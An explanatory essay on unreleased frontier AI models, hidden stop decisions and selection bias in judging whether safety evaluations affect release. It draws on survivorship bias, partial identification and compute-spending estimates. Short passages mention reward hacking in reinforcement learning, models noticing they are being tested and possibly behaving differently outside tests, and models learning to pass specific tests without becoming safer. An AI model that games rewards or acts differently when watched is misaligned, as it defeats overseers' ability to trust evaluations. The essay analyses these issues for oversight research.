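# Unreleased AI models, abandoned training runs and the selection problem in judging the influence of evaluations

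## How a frontier model reaches release and what the public sees

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and they plan, train and test each one for a long time before anyone outside the company can use it. The testing includes evaluations, which measure what the model can do and how it tends to behave. If the results are bad enough, or for unrelated reasons, the company may make a stop decision, which is a decision not to train the model, continue or scale up its training, use it internally, or release it. Some stop decisions become news, but others remain unknown to outsiders and are called hidden stops.

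Developers and governments give evaluations considerable weight, so it matters whether evaluations change what developers train and release. The natural way to find out is to read the reports published with released models and see how often a test result changed anything. Whether released models are enough to answer the question depends on what happens to models before release and how much of that outsiders can see.

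### From plan to release

A company can stop at any of the steps below. The right-hand column is a judgement based on what companies usually publish, not a count of cases.

| Step | Stop decision open to the company | Usual public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Not to start the project | None, unless the company had announced it |
| Small-scale experiments | Not to scale up | None |
| Pretraining | To halt the run or discard its result | None |
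| Reinforcement learning | To pause the run, return to an earlier version or give up | None as a rule, though a company may announce a long pause |
| Internal deployment | To keep the model from employees, or take it back | Little |
| Evaluation | To send the model back for more training or testing | None until launch, and then only if the company tells the story |
| Launch decision | To delay, restrict or cancel the release | A restriction shows; a delay or cancellation shows only if outsiders expected the model |
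| Release | To narrow access or withdraw the model | Clear, because customers notice |

Developers first decide how much computing power and data the next model will get. Researchers then train small versions, which take less computing power and help to predict the results of a large run. Small runs can also be used to test safety. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training to check model behaviour and safeguards. But many trained models were never candidates for release. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that its standard research includes training and evaluating many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. So the fact that a model is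 unreleased is not, by itself, evidence that a test result stopped its release.

In pretraining, the company adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well across a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are both done in training runs, which are continuous processes of fitting parameters. During a run, the company saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model it can return to if something goes wrong.

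Reward hacking is a problem in reinforcement learning where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as its developers intended. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes OpenAI's proposed remedies, which include penalties for such behaviour during training and a live monitor that can automatically pause a run before harm occurs. OpenAI argued in the guidelines themselves, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to justify the decision to continue, but this requirement would not by itself make the decision public.

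Pauses also vary widely in length. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI expects its teams to pause an affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is a false positive. A one-hour halt and a three-month halt are both literally stop decisions, so anyone counting such decisions has to state a minimum length.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the public ever gets it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model, while other authors count only models that nobody outside can use. The risks increase at this step because the model gets more access. At OpenAI, employees can let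 an internally deployed model reach the internet, the workplace chat service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese news site ITHome in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting publicly on such models, although California and the EU now require developers to give regulators some information about internal use.

The vocabulary makes this harder to follow. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies and governments might govern internal deployment, finds that "deploy" can in most cases mean more than public or commercial release. A promise not to deploy a model until it is safe therefore may or may not prevent employees from using it.

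OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI explained when it updated its safety framework that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, recommends whether to launch a model and the company's leadership decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. At both companies, people responsible for the business also weigh the test results, so an outsider who learns that they held a model back cannot tell from that alone why they did so.

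### Two kinds of evaluation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, or by breaking into computer networks. Testers want to see the model's best performance, because an attacker would look for it too. A poor score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. In its public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some tests in a past round lacked basic techniques for drawing out ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low.

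An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to deceive, exceed its instructions or take risky actions that nobody asked for. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in mid-2026, Anthropic measured, among other things, how well the model kept to the company's written principles, how well it resisted misuse, and how often it began risky behaviour on its own initiative. The company also found that the model was significantly more likely than its predecessors to remark that it was being tested. This is a problem for alignment evaluations in general, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one.

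The difference affects what a company does next. If a model can help with a cyberattack, the company can keep the capability and add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers, limits on who may use it, and tighter security for the model. If the model deceives its users, filters help less, and further training is the more direct response. In practice, companies consider both kinds of evidence together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) summarises the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8 under the company's safety policy. They covered chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by a model in a position of trust.

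Many of these judgements compare a new model with one already released. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and had no new concerning alignment properties. Fable 5 was already generally available, and Anthropic had assessed its alignment risk as very low. This approach seems reasonable, but it means that for many launches the evaluation had little chance of stopping the release, because the developer had already made the decision that mattered when it released the more capable model.

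### Frameworks, cards and reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties evaluation results to required safeguards or pauses. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described an early official version, in which developers would assess risks, set thresholds in advance, commit to particular precautions at each threshold, and be ready to pause if those precautions were not in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes a similar approach, with two levels. A model that reaches the High level in an area such as biology needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, so a Critical rating can in principle halt training as well as release.

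Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has moved away from firm triggers for a pause. The first version committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delay in some circumstances, for instance when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and it cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

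This kind of discretion is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and Murray of the risk-management organisation SaferAI and their colleagues, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score is 18% and the highest is 34%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and the frameworks often left it unclear who could veto a launch. If a framework said plainly that a given result forbids release, an outsider could check whether the company complied. When the wording is this loose, an outsider can't tell from a launch after a worrying result whether the evaluations influenced the decision.

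Test results reach the public mainly through two kinds of document. One is the system card, a report published with a model that sets out the tests the company ran before release and what it concluded from them. Anthropic publishes one with each model it releases, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of such documentation as uneven across the industry. Because a system card accompanies a release, an unreleased model will ordinarily not have one.

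A risk report is a periodic report on a company's models as a whole. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months. Each should describe how the models might cause catastrophe, the evidence on their capabilities and behaviour, the precautions in force and how well they work, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. A risk report covers security controls and safeguards at greater length than a system card does. The policy also provides for outside review in some cases. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

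Risk reports cover some unreleased models. Anthropic must include an internally deployed model if it judges that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of models in earlier reports, and it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that judgment. It must also review decisions to deploy such models internally between reports. The policy does not require it to review decisions *not* to deploy one. Anthropic may include abandoned training runs and finished models that were never used internally, but it does not have to.

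### What counts as "a model"

The account so far is simplified, because "model" can mean a base model, a checkpoint or a product. A base model is the result of pretraining, a checkpoint is a version saved at one moment in training, and a product is a named offering with a price, safeguards and a launch date. One base model can yield several products, through different reinforcement learning or through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their internal models belong to the same families as the public ones, because outsiders cannot otherwise trace these relations.

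A company can cancel a product and still keep its base model. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, it announced a decision about a named product, which does not establish what happened to the base model. The company might train that base model again and sell the result under another name, or keep using it internally. OpenAI's guidelines also recommend using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the company's own containment systems, The Indian Express reported. A statement that a company "stopped the model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what was stopped and at which step.

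### What can follow a bad result

Suppose an evaluation goes badly, in the sense that its result argues against proceeding as planned. The company may launch anyway and change nothing. If it does react, there are four broad outcomes:

- *Cancellation*: the company gives up the planned release for good, or ends the run.
- *Delay*: the same model comes out, later than planned.
- *Restricted release*: only some customers get the model, or the public gets a version without some of its capabilities.
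- *Repair followed by launch*: the company retrains the model or strengthens the safeguards around it, and then releases it.

These outcomes overlap. A repair takes time, so it usually delays release, and a restricted release may gradually widen into a general one. The outcomes also do not seem equally likely, judging by how companies describe their procedures. OpenAI's examples of recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group range from approving a deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections, and most of these point to repair. Cancellation is not among the examples, though the leadership could decide on it.

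A list of launches shows some of these outcomes much more clearly than others. Outsiders can see that a release is restricted, though they may not know why. A delayed model appears with its actual release date, so outsiders who never knew the planned date cannot tell that it was late. A repaired model looks the same as one that passed at the first attempt, unless the system card reports the earlier failure. A cancelled model does not appear in the list.

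## How a record made mostly of launches distorts estimates of influence

Someone who reads only the system cards of launched models will not see the cancelled models. If evaluations led to the cancellations, those models are missing because of the effect the reader is trying to measure. Selection bias is the error that arises when observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones. Survivorship bias is a type of selection bias in which only the cases that got through some process, such as a battle or a launch review, remain visible.

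A record made mostly of launches can understate or overstate the influence of evaluations, depending on why developers stopped the unreleased models. If they stopped them for reasons unrelated to evaluations, adding those models to the count makes evaluations look less influential. Finding the direction and size of the error takes some arithmetic, most of which statisticians and social scientists developed for other purposes.

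### Aircraft that returned

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, wrote memoranda on how to estimate a plane's weak points when analysts can inspect only the planes that return. They were later reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). In the popular version of the story, Wald tells the military to put armour where the returning planes have no bullet holes. Little of this version is documented. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the only evidence on this work is the memoranda and two short, vague mentions in a memoir by Allen Wallis. The memoranda are more useful than the legend because they show what else Wald had to know to make his estimates.

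In one hypothetical example, 400 planes fly a mission and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four, for a total of 202 hits. The fuselage took 78 of these hits and the engines only 39, so an analyst who considered only these counts might put the armour on the fuselage.

Wald began with the danger of an average hit. If a plane survives any one hit with probability q, then the planes that came back with one hit are a fraction q of all those hit once, the planes that came back with two hits are a fraction q² of those hit twice, and so on. Dividing by these fractions recovers the number of planes originally hit, which must be 160, since 240 of the 400 escaped without a hit:

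68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85. Wald then compared each part's share of the observed hits with its share of the plane's surface. The engines make up 27% of the surface but have only 19% of the hits on returning planes. If enemy fire falls evenly over the surface, some engine hits are missing, presumably because the planes that took them crashed. The chance of surviving an engine hit is (0.193 / 0.269) × 0.85, or 0.61, so an engine hit brings the plane down 39% of the time, compared with 5% for a fuselage hit.

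This calculation uses the number of planes that set out and the distribution of hits over all planes, including the lost ones. Nobody could get either from the returning planes. Wald used a simple case to prove that the distribution is indispensable. In his example, a plane has two areas, and every hit on the returning planes is in the first. Enemy fire might never reach the second area, or every hit there might be fatal, and the returning planes would look the same either way. Wald suggested working out the distribution from what was known about the spread of the guns' fire, or by shooting dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they landed.

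If no system card ever reported a disastrous test result, the reason could be that no frontier model had one, or that every developer who got one withheld the model. The share of projects that evaluations stop depends on both how often results are bad and how often a bad result leads to a stop. If evaluations stop 5% of projects, perhaps 5% get bad results and all of those stop, or perhaps half get bad results and one in ten of those stops. Most people would call evaluations decisive in the first case and weak in the second. So even a perfect count of stops wouldn't fully show how much influence evaluations have. An outsider would also want to know the test results of all the projects, recorded before anyone decided what to do about them.

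Wald's answer also depends on the assumption that a second hit is no more dangerous than a first. In another example, he let the chance of survival fall by between 10% and 20% with each further hit. He could then say only that a plane's probability of surviving its first hit was between 0.844 and 0.974. Military analysts later applied Wald's methods to data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. They had an advantage over anyone studying AI developers, because an air force knows how many planes it sent out.

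### Choosing cases by their outcome

Enemy fire determined which planes Wald could examine, but researchers can produce the same error themselves by choosing cases based on their outcomes. Geddes (1990) examined this habit in comparative politics in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Her first example concerns scholars who wanted to explain why some developing countries grew so fast. They often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, where governments tightly controlled workers and unions, and many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

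Geddes pointed out that studying only successes can show what they have in common, but not whether the failures lack it. She scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. She left out some groups of countries because the theory did not apply to them or their growth had obvious other causes. In this wider sample, the relationship disappeared. The slope was slightly negative, and repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth.

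Geddes got a very different result for East Asia alone, where repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Researchers who studied East Asia had not deliberately chosen fast growers, but the region's countries grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing by region came close to choosing by outcome. Geddes tested three well-known studies this way, and each conclusion changed when she chose cases without regard to their outcome. She cautioned that a simple comparison of repression and growth cannot refute the theory, since a relationship might reappear after allowing for other influences.

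Studying only launched models selects on the outcome "released", and studying only famous cases of withheld models is just as much of an error. Suppose a researcher finds five withheld models, all of which had alarming test results. That would seem to show that alarming results keep models off the market, but the five cases can't show how many models with equally alarming results were released. As in the East Asian example, a researcher can also select on the outcome unintentionally. They might study the companies that publish the longest system cards because there is more to read. If those companies are also more willing to stop a project, the sample has been selected partly on the outcome.

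*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that qualitative researchers have reason to worry about this bias even if they do not care how far their findings generalise. This seems to apply to a detailed history of a single withheld model, even one that makes no claim about other models. Claiming that a test result caused the developer to stop implies that the developer would have gone ahead with a better result. The best evidence for that is usually what the developer did with similar models that tested better.

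### The share of projects that evaluations stop

To put launches and stops into one estimate, take all the projects on which developers reached a decision in some period. Let L be the number of launches and K the number of stops known to the public, of which evaluations caused k. Let h be the number of hidden stops, and q the share of these that evaluations caused. The share of all projects that evaluations stopped is then

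(k + qh) / (L + K + h)

The denominator, L + K + h, counts every project on which someone made a decision. "Caused" here means that the developer would have gone ahead if the results had been better. In practice, safety and commercial reasons often mix, so k is partly a judgement, but the example below treats it as known.

Suppose there are 40 launches and two known stops, both caused by evaluations, so that L = 40 and K = k = 2. The estimate depends heavily on what goes into it:

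| Cases included | Calculation | Share stopped by evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Launches only | 0 / 40 | 0% |
| Launches and known stops | 2 / 42 | 4.8% |
| The same, plus 20 hidden stops, none caused by evaluations | 2 / 62 | 3.2% |
| The same, plus 20 hidden stops, all caused by evaluations | 22 / 62 | 35.5% |

The figure from launches alone is hardly an estimate. It would be zero whatever developers did, because a launched model is by definition one that nobody stopped. Comparing the 4.8% from all the public cases with the range from 3.2% to 35.5% is more interesting, because it shows that hidden stops can lower the estimate as well as raise it.

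The true share is a weighted average of the share among public cases, k / (L + K), and the share among hidden stops, q. Counting the hidden stops therefore raises the estimate if q is greater than k / (L + K), lowers it if q is smaller, and leaves it unchanged if they are equal. In the example, the threshold is 4.8%, so one evaluation-caused stop among the 20 hidden ones, or 5%, is just enough to push the true share above the public figure. The threshold rises as more evaluation-caused stops become public. With 40 launches and ten known stops, all caused by evaluations, the public share is 20%, and at least five of the 20 hidden stops would have to be caused by evaluations for the true share to be higher.

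The range in the example is an instance of a general result in economics. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives limits on the probability of an event when some outcomes are missing. The starting point is that any such probability splits into two parts:

P(event) = P(event | observed) × P(observed) + P(event | missing) × P(missing)

If researchers know P(missing), the share of cases that are missing, the only unknown on the right-hand side is P(event | missing), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lower limit and setting it to 1 gives the upper limit, so the limits differ by P(missing). In the example, the limits are 3.2% and 35.5%, and the difference is 20 / 62, or 32.3%.

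A larger sample does not narrow these limits. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the number of observations grows, from identification problems, which do not. A larger sample of the same kind also has more missing observations. If the AI industry grew tenfold, to 400 launches, 20 known stops and 200 hidden ones, the limits would still be 3.2% and 35.5%.

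The situation with AI is worse in one respect, because a survey researcher usually knows how many people failed to answer, whereas outsiders do not know h, the number of hidden stops. Statisticians call a sample censored when they know how many cases are missing, and truncated when the missing cases leave no trace in the data. The public record of AI projects is much closer to truncated. The next table keeps the 40 launches and two known stops and varies h.

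| Hidden stops | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 14.9% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 35.5% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 71.8% |

If h has no maximum, the range widens toward 0% to 100%. Learning the number of hidden stops would help a good deal, even if the reasons for them stayed secret. Someone who had allowed for 100 and then learned that there were only five could lower the upper limit from 71.8% to 14.9%.

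The number also depends on what counts as a project. If h included exploratory research models, it would be very large, and the share would be of little use for understanding release decisions. It seems better to count only projects that the developer at some point intended to take further. That is harder for outsiders, who would need to know about the developer's intentions as well as its models.

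### Assumptions that would narrow the range

The quickest way to get a single number is to assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, because whatever keeps an outcome from being observed is often related to the outcome.

The assumption that hidden decisions resemble public ones is ambiguous when the hidden decisions are all stops. If the 20 hidden decisions resembled the 42 public ones as a group, the estimate would stay at 4.8%. But they can't, because 40 of the 42 public decisions were launches. If the hidden stops instead resemble the two known stops, both of which evaluations caused, then q is 1 and the estimate is 35.5%, more than seven times as high.

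According to what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. There are many options between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single number, and a study from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how to use them. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, set out to estimate what fraction of the population had been infected. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had been tested, so with no assumption about untested people, the infection rate could have been almost anything.

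Manski and Molinari then added the assumption that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This was highly plausible, because people usually needed symptoms or close contact with a known case to get a test. Together with assumptions about test accuracy, this assumption narrowed the range to 0.1% to 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% in New York, and 0.3% to 51.0% in Italy.

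The same approach works in principle for hidden stops. In a modified example with 40 launches, 20 hidden stops and four known stops, two of them caused by evaluations, the share lies between 3.1% and 34.4% without further assumptions. If evaluations caused hidden stops *at most* as often as known ones, q is no more than one half, and the range becomes 3.1% to 18.8%. If they caused hidden stops *at least* as often, the range becomes 18.8% to 34.4%. Either assumption would halve the width of the range. But Manski and Molinari could determine the direction of their inequality from the testing rules, and no equivalent rule governs what AI companies disclose.

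Such limits can rule things out even when they are wide. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by 6 April 2020, but Manski and Molinari showed, under their assumptions, that the death rate among all infected people was at most 8.6%. The usual figure was too high because its denominator included only cases found by testing. Still, a common complaint is that such limits are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran came to that view in 1977 about an early relative of the method, as Manski recounts. Manski answers that when the limits are wide, researchers should accept that they cannot draw conclusions as strong as they would like.

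Another approach is to model the selection itself. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated selection bias as a case of leaving a relevant variable out of a regression, and applied the idea to women's labour supply. Wages are a convenient way to explain it. Researchers see wages only for women who have jobs, and women who could earn little are less likely to take one. Let x be what researchers can measure, such as education, and u everything they can't. The average outcome among the people in the sample is then

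E(outcome | x, selected) = βx + E(u | x, selected)

An ordinary regression omits the last term. If unmeasured influences affect both the outcome and who gets into the sample, the term is not zero, and the estimated effect of x wrongly includes part of the term's effect. In general, nobody can tell in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low. To correct it, researchers first use information on everyone, including those outside the sample, to estimate how likely each person was to be in it. They then use these estimates to calculate the missing term and add it to the regression.

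For AI projects, the first stage would require a list that includes unreleased ones and gives basic facts about each, such as its developer, date and size. The test results could stay confidential at that stage. Researchers would also need something that affects whether a project becomes visible but is otherwise unrelated to how much evaluations matter, such as a reporting rule that covers only some projects. Without it, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about how the unmeasured influences are distributed.

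### Unequal publicity

The two known stops in the example may have become public through an announcement or a leak. If the reason for a stop affects how likely it is to become public, the known stops are themselves a biased sample. Medical researchers have the same worry about unpublished drug trials.

Suppose that developers stop 500 projects, 100 because of safety evaluations and 400 for commercial reasons. The true share of safety stops is 20%. What outsiders see depends on how often each kind comes out:

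| Disclosure rates | Known safety stops | Known commercial stops | Apparent share of safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of both kinds | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 50% of safety stops, 5% of commercial ones | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| 5% of safety stops, 50% of commercial ones | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |

An outsider who counted the known stops correctly could therefore conclude that safety accounts for most stops or for almost none, even if the true share were the same in both cases.

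The true odds of a safety stop against a commercial one are 1 to 4. The apparent odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two disclosure rates. If safety stops are ten times as likely to be disclosed, the apparent odds are 10 to 4, so safety stops make up 71% of the stops outsiders hear about. Only the ratio of the rates matters, so with disclosure rates of 5% and 0.5%, outsiders would hear of far fewer stops but still get 71%. Searching harder for announcements and leaks therefore doesn't help unless it finds proportionally more of the under-reported commercial stops.

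This also affects the formula, because the known stops are a natural basis for estimating q, the share of hidden stops that evaluations caused. If half the safety stops and 5% of the commercial ones are disclosed, 50 safety stops and 380 commercial ones stay hidden. The true q is about 12%, but the estimate from the known stops is 71%. If 5% of the safety stops and half the commercial ones are disclosed instead, 95 safety stops and 200 commercial ones stay hidden. The true q is then about 32%, but the estimate is 2.4%. The error arises because disclosing a safety stop moves it from the hidden group to the known group, which lowers the share of safety stops in the first and raises it in the second.

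Companies' choices about what to announce could make safety stops look either more or less common than they are. A company that announces a safety stop may gain a reputation for caution, and it also shows customers and investors that it has built something powerful. A company that cancels a model because it was too expensive or no better than a competitor's has little to gain from an announcement. These incentives would make safety stops look too common. But a safety stop can also attract regulators, lawsuits and alarming headlines, particularly if the model did something dangerous during testing, so a company may prefer to deal with it quietly. The balance probably differs between companies, and it may have shifted as governments and journalists began to pay more attention. Without independent evidence on disclosure rates, it would be unwise to correct the count of safety stops in either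 direction.

Concern about publicity can also affect which reason a company gives for a stop when it has both a safety problem and a weak product. Suppose companies described ten of the 20 known commercial stops in the second row of the table as safety decisions. The apparent share would rise from 71% to 86%, and a fuller list of stops would not correct the error because the stated reasons would still be wrong.

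### Projects never begun

A full list of stops with accurate reasons would still miss some of the influence of evaluations. A developer might decide not to start a project because it expects the resulting model to fail its tests, or to need safeguards that would cost too much. There is then no model to test, and usually no decision that anyone would record as a stop, so the project is not in L, K or h. Counting such projects would add the same number to the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so leaving them out can only make evaluations look less influential.

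Economists have met this problem in merger control, where companies must notify a competition authority before merging and the authority can forbid the merger. Companies and their lawyers know roughly what an authority will accept, and they may never propose a merger they expect it to block. The small number of mergers that authorities forbid may therefore understate the policy's effect.

Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros (2009), in *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow*, tried to measure this deterrent effect. They could not observe the mergers that companies had abandoned before notification, so they used data on how many mergers companies notified in different jurisdictions over time and what each authority had recently done. They estimated how the number of notifications in later periods was affected by prohibitions, by monitoring, and by remedies, in which the authority lets a merger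 proceed on conditions such as the sale of part of the business. Prohibitions led to fewer notifications afterwards, while remedies led, if anything, to slightly more. So a prohibition appears to have an effect well beyond the merger it stops, and a count of prohibitions misses that effect.

A drop in notifications does not show which mergers companies gave up, and some of them might have been harmless. An authority's actions may also coincide with economic changes that affect mergers anyway, so it helps to compare many jurisdictions over time. Still, the study uses the number of notifications to measure an effect that can't be observed directly.

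An equivalent study of AI would need such a number. It exists for mergers because the law requires companies to notify the authority before they go ahead. For AI, it would be a count of planned training runs or intended releases, registered before anyone knew the test results. Researchers would also need stops with known dates, differences in strictness between companies or countries, and data on other things that affect how many projects developers start, such as the price of computing power. Even then, the statistics might be weak, because far fewer companies train frontier models than propose mergers, and each starts only a small number of large projects.

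A competition authority is also independent of the companies it judges, whereas an AI developer often runs its own evaluations and decides how to respond to them. Its planners may know the likely result long before the formal test and adjust the project gradually, for example by leaving data about dangerous biology out of the training set. The project still goes ahead, so a count of projects started would miss the change.

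The result on merger remedies may apply here too, although the analogy is loose. If developers expect a bad test result to lead at worst to some retraining and a short delay, evaluations may do little to discourage risky projects. They could even encourage some, because a developer that trusts its tests to catch problems may be more willing to begin. Merger data cannot settle this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that deterrence is large just because it cannot be seen.

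### Models repaired and then launched

A count of stops also misses how evaluations change the models that launch. When a developer repairs a model after a bad result and then releases it, the evaluation has changed the product, perhaps a great deal, but the formula counts the model as one of the L launches and adds nothing to the numerator.

The correction is easy to write down. Let r be the number of launched models that developers repaired because of an evaluation. The share of projects that evaluations changed in some way, whether by a stop or by a repair, is

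(k + r + qh) / (L + K + h)

If developers had repaired ten of the 40 launched models in the example, evaluations would have changed 12 of the 42 public projects, or 28.6%, but counting only stops would still give 4.8%. With 20 hidden stops, the share would be between 19.4% and 51.6%, depending on how many of those stops evaluations caused. Even the lower limit is about four times the figure from known stops. If developers usually respond to a bad result by repairing the model, as companies' own descriptions of their procedures suggest, omitting repairs may well cause more error than omitting hidden stops.

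"Repair" is hard to define, though. Developers test and adjust models throughout training, so under a loose definition r would equal L and the share would be close to 100% for any company that tests at all. A useful definition would require that the developer had a version it was otherwise ready to release, and that the test result led it to change that version in a way that mattered for safety. Outsiders can rarely check either condition from a system card that covers only the final version.

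A repair may also improve a model's score more than its safety. If a developer trains a model until it passes a particular test, the model may have become safer, or it may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble the test, which is a particular concern with models that recognise tests. Both outcomes count towards r because the evaluation changed what the developer released, but the purpose of the evaluation was to make the model safer. To tell the two apart, someone would have to test both the earlier checkpoint and the released model on something the developer had not used during the repair.

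## How many models are never released, and how outsiders learn of them

The estimates in the previous section depend heavily on the number of hidden stops. Frontier developers do not publish that number, or the total number of models they train, which would at least set an upper limit. Outsiders have only a few financial figures, which indicate how much computing goes into work other than released models, and scattered reports of particular unreleased models.

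### Computing budgets

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2024. OpenAI rented almost all of its computing power that year, so its cloud bills cover nearly everything it trained. Documents that OpenAI prepared for investors, reported on by The Information and The New York Times, listed $3 billion for training that year, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, which would make the actual research computing spending in 2024 $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

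The next step was to cost the final training runs, meaning the runs that produced the versions OpenAI released. Epoch AI took the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025, since companies train models some months before they release them. The largest was GPT-4.5, whose cost is

number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, the high values about $1.2 billion, and values in the middle about $400 million. For other models, such as GPT-4o, Epoch AI estimated the number of calculations in the run and converted it into dollars. By these estimates, the final runs cost just under $500 million in total, or 9.6% of R&D spending.

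The exact percentage is uncertain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections, and Epoch AI itself calls the spending figures quite uncertain. But the general conclusion would hold even if the figures were fairly far off. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D spending would be $6 billion and the share would fall to 8%. If GPT-4.5 cost the full $1.2 billion, that run would account for about 24% of the $5 billion, so most of the money would still have gone elsewhere.

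Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended Epoch AI's estimate to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They calculated the cost of each run as

training calculations / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining, and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁵ calculations on the chips they considered would then cost between $12 million and $56 million.

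| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends a good deal on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo research. Denain and Wu also caution that they measured spending rather than computation. Final runs use chips more fully than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

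OpenAI is the only frontier developer of the three, and its figure is from 2024. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The $50 billion presumably includes the cost of serving customers, so applying the old 10% to it would be a mistake.

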